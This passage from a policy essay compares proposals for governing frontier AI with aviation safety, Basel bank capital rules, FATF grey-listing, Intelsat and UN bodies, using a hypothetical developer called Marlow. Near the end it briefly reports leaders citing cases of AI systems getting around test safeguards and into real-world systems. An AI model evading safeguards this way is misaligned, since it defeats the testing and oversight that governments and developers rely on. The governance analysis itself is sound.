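If Marlow's home country repealed its AI law and lost its certificate, Marlow would lose its customers in certified countries, and so would a local carmaker that had used Marlow's model to design its brakes. The carmaker would then lobby for a new law. This would put much more pressure on Marlow than Altman's plan to withhold technology that Marlow already has. Marlow also would not have to show its methods to foreign inspectors, because its own country's regulators would inspect it.

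The plan would be hardest to enforce against the countries that matter most. The US could shut out Thai airlines with little harm to itself, but if the US lost its certificate under the plan, the other members would have to give up American models and everything made with them. Trager and colleagues accept that the great powers' interests differ more over AI than over aviation, and that the departure of one key state could weaken the strict version of the plan or even make it collapse. They also note that software is harder to control than physical goods. A customs officer inspecting a brake can't tell which AI model helped design it, whereas airport staff can see which airline has landed.

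Countries also agree much less on what makes an AI model safe than on what makes an aircraft safe. Alan Tan, a professor of aviation law quoted in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*, points out that nobody disputes the need for rigorous aircraft safety, while people agree little on how far to prioritise safety in AI. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that people disagree more about what an AI test should measure than about airworthiness standards.

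Aviation has also learned much from crashes. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that the industry accepts some failures and invests heavily in learning from each one. That approach is reasonable when a failure destroys one aircraft, but it would be a poor way to discover that an AI model can help someone start an epidemic.

More recent versions of the idea tend to drop the trade penalties. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of Trager's co-authors, co-led the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It calls for a system centred on the UN and criticises export controls and "technological blockades", so its Chinese contributors would probably not welcome a ban on selling chips to uncertified countries. Regroup Playbook proposes an "ICAO for AI" that would agree on safety rules and leave export controls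 and access to computing to bilateral deals and smaller groups. Governments would find this easier to accept, as they did in 1944. Penalties could come later, but in aviation the first FAA ratings came 45 years after ICAO opened.

Accident reporting may be the easiest part of the aviation system to copy soon. Under ICAO's rules, investigators try to find out what happened and prevent a repeat, without assigning blame. *Beyond Training* cites a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to apply this approach to the EU's AI law by separating incident reports from legal liability and having an independent authority investigate. Developers might then report near misses they would otherwise hide, and a forum could share the lessons without first deciding which countries may trade with each other.

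## Banking standards and the banks governments bought in 2008

Altman's July article also cited international financial standards as a model for an AI forum. Banks had followed shared international rules for twenty years before the 2008 crisis, yet governments still had to buy large stakes in them. Britain bought most of Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and did not sell its last shares until 2025. Meanwhile, regulators rewrote the rules that had failed to keep the bank solvent.

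### The Basel Committee and its capital rule

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the rules on how much capital banks must have to absorb losses. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich countries, set it up at the end of 1974 after the West German bank Herstatt failed, according to *History of the Basel Committee*, published by its host, the Bank for International Settlements. Brookings commentary on AI wrongly says that G7 leaders created the committee in the aftermath of 2008. The committee took until 1988 to agree on a minimum for bank capital, so it is a poor example of a quick response to a crisis. It also failed to prevent the 2008 crisis, despite having existed for decades.

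The Basel Committee has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions and, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, "does not possess any formal supranational supervisory authority". Members promise to apply its standards to their internationally active banks. Each jurisdiction writes the standards into its own law, and its own supervisor enforces them. Since 2012 the members have reviewed each other's rules and published the results. In 2014 the reviewers graded the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", but the EU faced no penalty.

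Even so, virtually every country with international banks adopted the 1988 accord. The Basel Committee's members wanted to stop banks in countries with lax rules from undercutting their own, and restraining a race between AI developers poses the same problem. In 1992 they also agreed that a country could keep out a foreign bank if its home supervisor fell short of minimum standards, much as the US keeps out airlines from countries with weak regulators.

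Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, and most of it comes from shareholders. The 1988 accord required banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets, a total that counts safer loans at less than full value. US rules currently count an ordinary mortgage at 50%, according to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). A bank with $200 million of these mortgages would have $100 million of risk-weighted assets and need $8 million of capital.

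Suppose the bank has exactly $8 million of capital and has to write off $2 million of bad loans. It now has $6 million of capital and $198 million of mortgages, which require $7.9 million of capital. It must either raise $1.9 million from investors or sell $48 million of its mortgages. In an ordinary year it could probably do either. In late 2008 investors were afraid to put money into banks, and many banks were trying to sell loans at the same time.

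The 8% requirement was also weaker than it looked, because banks could meet most of it with certain kinds of debt. They needed only about 2% in common equity, the money that ordinary shareholders have put in or left in the business. Basel III, the post-crisis reforms, raised the common equity requirement to 7%, including a 2.5% buffer. A bank that dips into the buffer has to limit its dividends and bonuses.

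Large banks could still avoid much of the increase by using their own models to calculate how risky their loans were. The committee's final reforms, agreed in 2017, therefore added an output floor, which stops a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what they would be under the standard weights. The following example applies the rules to the bank with $200 million of mortgages.

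| Rule | Risk-weighted assets | Common equity needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis, 2% | $100 million | $2 million |
| Basel III, 7%, with the standard weight of 50% | $100 million | $7 million |
| Basel III, 7%, if the bank's own model gives a weight of 15% | $30 million | $2.1 million |
| The same model with the output floor | $72.5 million | $5.1 million |

Before the crisis, a bank with $2 million of common equity could have held all $200 million of the mortgages. Under a 7% requirement and the standard risk weight, the same bank could hold about $57 million of them.

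### The final Basel III rules in late 2026

The 2017 reforms were supposed to take effect in January 2022. By early December 2026, the US, the EU and the UK had still not applied all of them.

| | Most of the final rules | Rules on trading risk |
|---|---|---|
| US | Proposed in March 2026, with a final vote expected in December | Part of the same package |
| EU | In force since January 2025 | Softened for three years from January 2027 |
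| UK | Due in January 2027 | Due in January 2027, or January 2028 for banks using their own models |

American regulators first proposed their version in 2023. It went beyond the international text and failed after opposition from Congress, the banks and some Federal Reserve governors, according to Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026). That plan would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 20%, the Arabic-language newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported in October. The March 2026 proposals would instead cut the common equity that the largest banks must hold by up to 4.8%, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026). Michelle Bowman, who leads the Federal Reserve's work on supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the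 year, according to Schroeder's *Bowman* (2026).

The US also rejected the output floor, which left the EU with a difficult choice about its own, according to Wilkes (2026), in *Europe’s next chore*. The March proposals would limit how much the rejection weakens American rules, because they would stop the largest banks from using their own models for the risk that borrowers default. European banks still use such models, so the floor can be expensive for them. Walker (2026), in *Rewriting the output floor*, found that making the EU's temporary relief from the floor permanent could give its banks the biggest cut in requirements by 2033.

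Delays to bank capital rules in some jurisdictions have led others to delay theirs. The European Commission postponed its rules on trading risk for two years, the most that EU law allowed, and in June adopted a multiplier to offset their cost to banks (The Brussels Times, *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*, 2026). It wanted to see what other major jurisdictions would do before choosing a permanent approach (Avcioglu, *EU delays new market risk capital rules for banks by 3 years*, 2026). It was still deciding in December, when Wilkes reported that it would probably drop one rebate (*EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, 2026). The British regulator gave a similar reason for waiting until 2028 to apply its rules on trading models (Prudential Regulation Authority, *PRA sets out adjustments to its market risk internal model approach*,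 2026).

The Basel standards have survived these delays. They set an international minimum, and countries can require more. In July the Bank of England reaffirmed a benchmark for British banks equivalent to about 11% in common equity, according to its *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026). It chose that level by weighing the cost of more expensive loans against the benefit of fewer crises. In November it announced cuts for the largest UK-focused lenders, after a review that would lower major banks' requirements by half a percentage point in all, according to The Standard's *Bank of England to cut capital requirements for UK-focused lenders* (2026). National regulators therefore have considerable influence over how safe banks are, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement since 2008 is due to the committee.

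An AI forum would probably face the same difficulty. If its members agreed that developers must test models before release and the United States then delayed the rule, other governments would hesitate to impose it on their own companies.

### Public lists and the pressure they create

Carney compared the AI forum at Évian to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of the Basel Committee and other financial standard-setters. The Board replaced a smaller forum in April 2009. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators use it to look for risks that existing rules miss and to review whether members have done what they promised. Its charter creates no legal obligations.

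The Financial Stability Board's most concrete product is a yearly list of the banks whose failure would threaten the world's financial system. The list affects these banks because national regulators have already agreed to make them hold extra common equity, equal to at least 1% of their risk-weighted assets. RBS was on the first list in 2011 and came off in 2018, after shrinking a great deal.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering, sends about five experts to a country for around ten working days to check its laws and how well they work. At least 27 weeks later, the FATF's members discuss the experts' report and may put the country on one of two lists. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes this process in detail. A country on the grey list has agreed to fix its problems under closer monitoring. A country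 on the blacklist is not cooperating, and the FATF asks other countries to take measures against it. In February 2021, the blacklist contained only Iran and North Korea, while 19 countries were on the grey list.

Grey-listing does not restrict anyone's transactions, but it may still reduce the capital flowing into a country. Kida and Paetzold (2021) tried to measure this effect in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, using quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. The effect is hard to isolate because listed countries have other problems that also put off investors.

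To separate the two, they used lasso, a statistical method that picks the most useful predictors from a large set. They started with 2,842 candidates, including exchange rates, credit ratings and US interest rates, and ran lasso once to predict capital inflows and again to predict grey-listing. Then they estimated the effect of grey-listing on inflows while controlling for every predictor that either run had picked. This protects against leaving out a variable that affects both inflows and grey-listing, but only if that variable has been measured.

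Grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an estimated 7.6% of GDP, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.6% to 10.5%. A country with a quarterly GDP of $10 billion would receive $760 million less from abroad. Direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by around 3% of GDP.

The result depends on which quarters count as the time of listing. The main estimate includes three quarters on each side of the announcement, and with only one quarter on each side the effect falls to 4.8%. Only about 0.7% of the observations involved grey-listing, so the estimate is based on few cases. One earlier study found no systematic effect on tax havens, while another found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments from abroad.

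Lagarda and Verastegui found a smaller effect, between 1.3% and 2.6% of quarterly GDP, in data on 86 countries, 45 of which had been grey-listed. They also found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points when the list was published. They think this happens because many banks' compliance software moves a country into a higher risk category when the list comes out. Their figures are probably more reliable than Kida and Paetzold's, because they allowed for global shocks by quarter rather than only by year. Only 40% to 70% of the lost money returned after a country left the list, perhaps because banks that have closed an account are slow to reopen it.

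The pressure has therefore had an effect, but more on laws than on how countries apply them. The task force's 2022 review found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. While 52% had the necessary rules for identifying who really owns a company, only 9% were applying them effectively. Lagarda and Verastegui cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap poorer countries in cycles of superficial compliance. Lagarda and Verastegui also caution that their results do not show whether money laundering has decreased. The round of evaluations that began in late 2025 gives more weight to whether the laws work.

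An AI forum that graded countries could have the same problem, because checking that Marlow's home country has a law on testing is much easier than checking that the tests would catch a dangerous model. The forum would also need companies to act on its grades as banks act on the grey list. Powerful countries might escape the consequences of a poor grade, as the US did in 2016, when FATF's evaluators gave it their lowest rating for its rules on company ownership but FATF did not grey-list it.

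### How Britain came to own RBS

None of these bodies could have put money into a failing bank. On 7 October 2008 the chairman of RBS told Alistair Darling, the British finance minister, that the bank would run out of cash within hours. Its assets were larger than Britain's yearly economic output, and its failure could have stopped payments across the country.

RBS had been complying with the Basel capital rule, reporting capital of 11.2% of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2007 against a minimum of 8%. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's main financial regulator, later estimated that RBS's common equity had been only about 2% under the stricter Basel III definition. A bank could satisfy the old standard with very little money to absorb losses, and RBS had just spent much of what it had on a share of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO.

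The UK government put £45.5 billion into RBS in 2008 and 2009 and came to own as much as 84% of it. It had UK Financial Investments, a company owned by the Treasury, manage the shares. The company was to act like a commercial investor, protecting the value of the shares and eventually selling them, while RBS's directors continued to run the bank. Ministers wanted to avoid choosing which businesses got loans and to reassure the remaining private shareholders.

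Governments did not always stay out of running the banks they had bought. In 2009 RBS promised to lend an extra £16 billion to businesses within a year in return for government insurance of its bad assets. It missed the target, partly because existing customers were paying off their debts. In January 2012 RBS's chief executive, Stephen Hester, gave up a bonus of nearly £1 million under political pressure. Politicians could get an individual decision reversed when it angered the public, but they had much more trouble changing the bank's ordinary business.

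### The small businesses RBS mistreated

RBS had a unit called the Global Restructuring Group that was supposed to help business customers in financial difficulty recover. Many of them complained that it charged them high fees, raised their interest rates and took their property. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which had by then taken over regulating how banks treat customers, commissioned an independent review of the unit's work with small and medium-sized businesses from 2008 to 2013. The state was RBS's majority owner for nearly all of that period.

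The review found that 92% of the potentially viable businesses in its sample had suffered some form of inappropriate treatment. In about one case in six, the treatment had probably caused serious financial distress. The review did not find that RBS had set out to push healthy businesses into the unit for profit, which was the most serious accusation against the bank. In 2016 RBS set aside about £400 million for compensation and refunds.

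The unit existed before the rescue, so state ownership did not create the problem, but it did not stop the abuses either. UK Financial Investments was responsible for protecting the value of the shares, and a unit that collected fees and recovered debts could look good by that measure. Customers' complaints and a 2013 report by Lawrence Tomlinson, a businessman advising the government, brought the abuses to wide attention.

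Regulation did not protect those customers either. In 2018 the FCA said it could not discipline the bank over the unit, because most lending to businesses fell outside its powers. As majority shareholder, the British government could in principle have intervened where the FCA could not, but it had set up its shareholding so that it would rarely do so. A government with a passive stake in Marlow would be in a similar position if the company mistreated its users in ways that no law covered.

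### What the rescues cost and earned

The government began selling its RBS shares in August 2015 at 330p each, having paid an average of about 502p. Its stake in the bank, by then renamed NatWest Group, fell below half in March 2022. It sold the last shares on 30 May 2025. Sales, dividends and fees had brought in about £35 billion, leaving a loss of about £10.5 billion, excluding the government's borrowing costs.

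Other rescues did better. Britain made a small profit on Lloyds, and the US made large ones on the bank Citigroup and the insurer AIG.

| Company | Public money | Largest stake | Gain or loss | Last shares sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBS | £45.5 billion | 84% | Loss of £10.5 billion | 2025 |
| Lloyds | £20.3 billion | 43% | Gain of £0.9 billion | 2017 |
| Citigroup | $45 billion | 34% | Gain of about $12 billion | 2010 |
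| AIG | Up to $182 billion | 92% | Gain of about $23 billion | 2012 |

Most American bank rescues had different terms. The Treasury invested about $205 billion in 707 banks through its main programme, usually by buying preferred shares that carried no vote on ordinary business. The shares typically paid a dividend of 5% a year, rising to 9% after five years, and the programme limited executives' pay. The rising dividend and the pay limits gave banks a reason to buy the government out quickly, and most of the largest had done so by the end of 2010. The Treasury also received warrants, so it gained if share prices recovered.

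A government can make a profit on an investment and still have been paid too little for the risk it took. In February 2009 a panel set up by Congress estimated that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for investments worth about $176 billion at the time. Warren Buffett had got a 10% dividend from Goldman Sachs a few weeks before the government accepted 5%. Similarly, Britain's £10.5 billion loss on RBS does not show that saving the bank was a mistake, since letting it fail might have cost far more.

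### What changed the banks' behaviour

The British government's majority ownership of RBS did not make the bank safe. In June 2013, more than four years after the state became its main owner, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks' finances, told RBS that it was £13.6 billion short of the 7% capital standard drawn from Basel III. The same review found a £3 billion shortfall at Barclays, which the government had never owned, and Barclays sold new shares to investors that autumn. In 2016, when the government still held nearly three-quarters of RBS's shares, the bank failed the Bank of England's yearly test of whether banks could survive a severe recession and had to produce a new plan to strengthen its finances.

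State ownership helped RBS change. The state could wait years for a dividend, and the Treasury pressed the bank to shrink its investment banking business. But private banks also had to meet the new capital standard, and most did so without a government shareholder. The standard still applies to NatWest now that the state has sold its shares. Governments that owned banks still needed Basel III to limit risk-taking, both at those banks and at the ones they did not own.

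However, the standard could not have rescued RBS in October 2008. A rule can require a bank to raise more capital, but that is little use when nobody will invest. The government could borrow when RBS could not, and it bought shares because another loan would have added to the bank's debts without covering its losses.

AI developers were in the opposite position in 2026, when private investors were ready to value OpenAI at hundreds of billions of dollars. The argument for putting public money into RBS would apply to Marlow only if investors abandoned it while hospitals or banks still depended on its models. The government might then have days to decide whether to keep Marlow running, and an AI forum would have no money to offer.

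## Communications satellites, where a US-led body owned the system

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, could raise its own money because its members owned the satellites. The United States led it, and each member's share of the costs, returns and votes depended on how much it was likely to use the system. It combined two ideas that OpenAI put forward separately in 2026, a US-led international body and a shareholding. Governments kept this joint ownership of satellites from 1964 to 2001, although they had earlier rejected joint ownership of dangerous nuclear plants, in the Baruch Plan, and of the main air routes.

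### Comsat, a private company with a public mandate

In 1960 AT&T, which handled almost all international calls from the US, told regulators that it wanted to build a satellite network. The satellites would move across the sky, so the network would need many of them and expensive ground stations to track them. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) describes the government's objections. AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poor countries, and the Kennedy administration wanted to reach them before they turned communist. The Pentagon preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and work with simpler ground stations. Kennedy also wanted a quick win in the space race.

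Officials disagreed about who should own the network. The State Department wanted public ownership, partly because it would look better abroad, and the Justice Department worried about a monopoly. The Defense Department preferred private ownership, which it thought would be quicker. A State Department official recalled for the COMSAT History Project that Senate opponents held up the bill for several weeks, until the administration agreed to extra hearings on foreign policy.

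The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 was a compromise. In it, the US Congress decided that the country would take part through Comsat, "a private corporation, subject to appropriate governmental regulation". Telephone and telegraph carriers held half of Comsat's shares and the general public held the rest. Six of its 15 directors represented the carriers, six represented the public, and the president appointed three. The president also supervised its dealings with foreign governments. The US government owned no shares in Comsat, so it led an international body that owned the technology without a state stake.

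### Shares and votes under the 1964 agreements

The first agreements, which opened for signature on 20 August 1964, listed 19 countries: the US, Canada, Australia, Japan and 15 European states. Each country chose an investor. Britain's was the Postmaster General, a government minister, while Japan's was a company. The investors' shares, called quotas, were based on estimates of international telephone traffic. The estimates also included long-distance calls within a country, which raised the US figure because of calls to and from places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico.

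The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists Comsat's quota as 61%, slightly more than the 60.1% that MacAskill and Hadshar give. The members expected the system to cost $200 million, so Comsat owed $122 million, Britain $16.8 million for its 8.4%, and Japan $4 million for its 2%.

Members also paid for the satellite capacity they used. These charges covered running costs, repaid the capital and provided a return on it. Members divided the repayments and returns by quota, so a country that used more than its share paid the others for the use of their capital.

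Each quota point carried one vote, so the US could win any ordinary vote alone. It also needed other members' votes on 14 important matters listed in the agreement.

| Type of decision | Votes needed | Where the US could find them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business | A majority of the votes cast | Its own 61 |
| The 14 listed matters, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite | 73.5 | Its own 61 plus 12.5 from other members |
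| Some of those matters, after 60 days without agreement | 69.5 | Its own 61 plus 8.5 from other members |

Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 votes between them. Even with their support, the US at first needed four more votes from Europe, so the European members, with 30.5 votes, could block a proposal if they stayed united. After 60 days, they could no longer block a proposal if the other three supported the US, which helps to explain why Washington had insisted on including those three. The Europeans could not outvote the US either, because all the members other than the US had only 39 votes between them.

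The US share fell as more countries joined, but the agreement limited newcomers to 17% in total and reduced existing members' quotas proportionally. The US would therefore keep at least 50.6%. If newcomers took up the full 17%, they could supply all 12.5 extra votes, and the US would no longer need European support. MacAskill and Hadshar report that members made most decisions unanimously, so these rules probably mattered mainly as a threat during negotiations.

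Comsat also managed the system. It designed the programme and chose contractors, although a committee of the members had to approve any contract above $500,000.

### What the members and the US gained

Members could use the network and received returns on their investment. They could also use inventions from its contracts without paying royalties, but only for work on the Intelsat system. When bids were similar in quality, price and delivery time, the managers tried to spread contracts among members in proportion to their quotas. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival network but realised they lacked the technology. They accepted limited influence in return for a promise to renegotiate.

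The US gained speed because it negotiated with a small group and left the hardest questions for later. The agreements came two years after the act passed, and the first satellite, Early Bird, went up in April 1965. The network reached every continent in 1969, two years after the date set in the agreement. The US also got the geostationary design it wanted. Every ground station needed the committee's approval, which gave the members common technical standards. American manufacturers were well placed to win contracts in the new market, and Hughes, a Californian company, built Early Bird.

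This bargain depended on American control of rockets. No other member could launch a communications satellite, and from 1965 US policy prohibited launching Intelsat's rivals from American soil. The treaty declared a single global system, but a country with its own rocket could have ignored the treaty.

### Renegotiation, Intersputnik and privatisation

The promised talks began in 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped the US vote at 40%, no matter how much the US used the system, and gave Comsat until 1979 to hand over management to Intelsat. They also let members set up separate systems if they followed an agreed procedure.

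The new board could decide an important matter if at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes agreed, or if all but three governors agreed, however few votes they held. With 40% of the votes, the US could block a decision under the first rule by itself, but it needed three other governors to block one under the second.

The Soviet Union and eight other socialist countries founded a separate organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. It remained tiny compared with Intelsat, partly because most Soviet long-distance traffic was domestic. Competition from its own members did Intelsat more damage. France and Germany launched a regional communications satellite, Symphonie, on an American rocket in 1974. Europe had its own rocket by 1979, and the first satellite of Eutelsat, a European regional system, went up in 1983. In a memorandum from the White House (1984), President Reagan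 declared that separate international systems were "required in the national interest". From 1988, transatlantic fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic.

After the Cold War, the US had less reason to support a shared network. Its negotiators pressed for private competition, but Gleason (1997) told Congress in *International Satellite Communications and the International Satellite Organizations, INTELSAT and Inmarsat* that the talks "have not moved swiftly or smoothly". The members approved privatisation in November 2000 (Reeker, 2000, *Privatization of Intelsat Commercial Operations*) and completed it the next year. They gave up ownership but kept a small treaty organisation to see that countries still had access to the network without discrimination.

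### The proposal for an "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill and Hadshar think governments could use early Intelsat as a model for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. They argue that AGI will mainly have commercial uses, so Intelsat, which sold a service and paid its investors, is a better comparison for a joint project than the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or CERN, the European physics laboratory. People who propose a joint project usually compare it to one of those two.

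The argument for modeling an international AGI project on Intelsat has several premises. No such project is feasible unless the US wants it, and Intelsat shows that a country with a large technical lead can gain by sharing. Weighted voting can satisfy the leader and still give allies real influence. A small group working under interim terms can move quickly, which matters if AGI is only a few years away. Governments that pay for a technology can also influence its design, as the US did when it chose geostationary satellites over AT&T's plan.

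The historical premises are sound, though they apply best to the first few years. The US wanted Intelsat partly to impress countries that might have sided with the Soviet Union. The US would need a comparably strong reason to share AI, and it cannot assume that its allies will accept the terms of 1964. It depends on the Dutch company ASML for chipmaking machines and on Taiwan's TSMC for the chips. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that this gives allies more bargaining power and could slow the talks.

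MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) develops the idea in detail. The nine founders would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI, and would ban training runs above 10^27 computing operations outside the project unless the project approved them. That limit is ten times the threshold Thomas proposed for his standards body. Half the data centres would be in the US, and leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut them down. Other countries that obeyed the rules would receive cheap access to the models and some of the equity, while countries that broke them would lose all trade in AI.

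This would serve more of the public aims than Altman's forum. Members would share profits, and the project could stop its own training in an emergency. The ban on rival projects would do much more to restrain a race than common testing standards, but only if China accepted it too. MacAskill would invite China to join, though not as a founder, because he presumes the US would refuse to have it as one.

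The US would hold 52% of the equity, the other founders 15%, and rule-abiding countries 10%. Later investors, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%, but the companies would have no votes. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If companies bought all of the last 23% and only voting shares counted, the US would have 52 of 77 votes, just over two-thirds. It would then need only the agreement of five other founders, and the draft treaty in MacAskill's appendix omits the requirement for founders to agree.

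### Objections and replies

In the early 1960s the US government had developed much of the satellite technology and controlled every American rocket, so it could overrule AT&T, which did not yet have a commercial satellite network. Frontier AI developers already own and sell their models. Marlow would have to become a contractor to the project or train frontier models only with its approval, and it would probably resist both. *Open global investment comparisons and critique* compares several designs and rates existing developers' openness to an Intelsat for AGI as low. Congress could still force the change, but it would have to overcome the companies' lobbying and perhaps compensate their shareholders.

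Cost is an even greater problem. Intelsat's original $200 million is worth about $2 billion today, while MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If founders paid in proportion to their equity, the US would owe $520 billion and the other eight a combined $150 billion. He concedes that such a sum might be politically difficult, but he wants the project to be far enough ahead of competitors so that it can slow down when its models become dangerous.

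*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a more gradual route to joint development. The US and its allies would start with a pilot project, promise to buy the next generation of advanced chips, and bring in other frontier projects if the pilot went well. This would let governments find out whether they can work together before spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

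AI is also much harder to separate from military power than communications satellites were, because the same model might write a company's software and plan a cyberattack. Armed forces could build their own classified satellites and leave civilian traffic to Intelsat, though even then American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to obtain some technical information. MacAskill and Hadshar respond that the project could limit full access to a few close allies. That would make secrets easier to keep, but China would be more likely to see the project as a military alliance.

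A reader of an online version of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* objected that a project with many members could hardly stop the technology from spreading. The reply was that members could share less than Intelsat did, for example by splitting an encrypted model among the founders so that no country could run it alone. Some spread might also be good, according to the reply, because it would prevent too much power from gathering in one place.

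A joint project would itself concentrate power. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project could become powerful relative to any single member state. MacAskill shares this concern, and also worries about bureaucracy and poor decisions. He tentatively prefers a coalition to a project run by the US alone, because a coalition would put more limits on any one government. He is less sure that a coalition would be better than well-regulated private companies, and in 2025 he and Hadshar did not claim that a joint project was the right approach.

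In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes leaving AGI development to private companies and encouraging people and governments worldwide to buy their shares. This could start without a treaty or much public money, and existing developers would find it easier to accept. Foreign investors would gain a share of profits and some votes, while the US government would still regulate the companies. Bostrom admits that other countries might prefer an Intelsat for AGI, since it could seem more legitimate and might spare their returns from American tax. His plan also gives most influence to people and countries with money to invest. Kenya, for example, could buy shares in Marlow, but probably too few to influence the company.

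Allies would also have to decide whether to trust interim terms. Europe got a better deal in 1973 partly because its technology was improving and the US expected its own lead to shrink. MacAskill's draft would postpone the final settlement, possibly until five years after AGI arrives or 2045, whichever comes first. If AGI had made the US much stronger by then, the US might have little reason to accept a smaller share.

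## The United Nations and G20 routes for AI

MacAskill's plan for a joint AI project starts with nine founders and gives the US the most votes. The United Nations has 193 members with one vote each in its General Assembly, and very few have a frontier AI developer. By late 2026 the UN had a scientific panel and a yearly meeting on AI, and leaders from 20 countries had asked UN members to consider a stronger institution. China had founded a separate organisation in Shanghai. The US government opposed global governance of AI and used its G20 presidency to argue for fewer regulators.

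### Advice and discussion at the UN

The General Assembly created both of the UN's AI bodies through Resolution 79/325 in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government representatives. They review existing research on the benefits, risks and effects of civilian AI. Their annual report may inform policy but not prescribe it.

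Ho and colleagues cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a precedent for this kind of expert assessment. But governments approve the IPCC's main summaries line by line, while scientists on the UN's AI panel can publish without that approval. This lets them work faster, but it also makes their findings easier for governments to ignore.

More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed 40 of them, with no more than two from any one country or institution. The US and China, which have most of the frontier developers, therefore have only four members between them. The limit makes the panel more representative, but the panel may lack people who have worked on the most capable models. In September Guterres invited experts from frontier developers and safety institutes to contribute, according to El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم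 المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

The General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the US and Paraguay against. The American delegate said the panel went beyond the UN's mandate, but no country has a veto in the assembly, so the US could not stop it. The panel had published its first thematic brief by September. It depends on existing research, so it would learn about Marlow's doubtful model only if Marlow or CAISI chose to share the test results.

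The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society. It first met in Geneva in July 2026. Under the resolution, the co-chairs summarise the discussion, so countries can attend without agreeing to anything. A second meeting is due in New York in 2027, and its co-chairs are supposed to consult governments on common priorities.

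Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, concludes that neither body can produce binding rules. That is true under their current mandates, but advice can contribute to a later treaty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report in 1990, and governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change two years later.

### The Norwegian-Finnish call for an institution

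On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Twenty-two leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission signed it, including the leaders of Canada, Germany, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The signatories cited recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and into real-world systems. The best known was the July breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

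The signatories called on companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment, and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also wanted governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

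The signatories addressed their demand for mandatory testing to companies, but Marlow cannot make a test mandatory for its competitors. Only governments can, and the signatories did not promise to pass such laws. Incident reporting is more practical, since governments can start sharing reports before they agree on tests or create an institution.

The capability thresholds are the most original part of the call. Suppose the institution sets a threshold for models that can break into a well-defended computer network without human help, and Marlow's doubtful model does this in a test. Marlow or its government would have to report the result, and the institution would then convene its members. This could give governments earlier warning than they have now, and a reason to discuss a dangerous model before its release.

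But the meeting would come too late if Marlow tested the model only after training it and someone had already stolen a copy. Members would also need to know in advance what they could do, such as asking Marlow's government to delay the release. The call sets no thresholds and creates no UN agency or testing scheme, as Hindustan Times reports in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), so governments would have to negotiate all of this.

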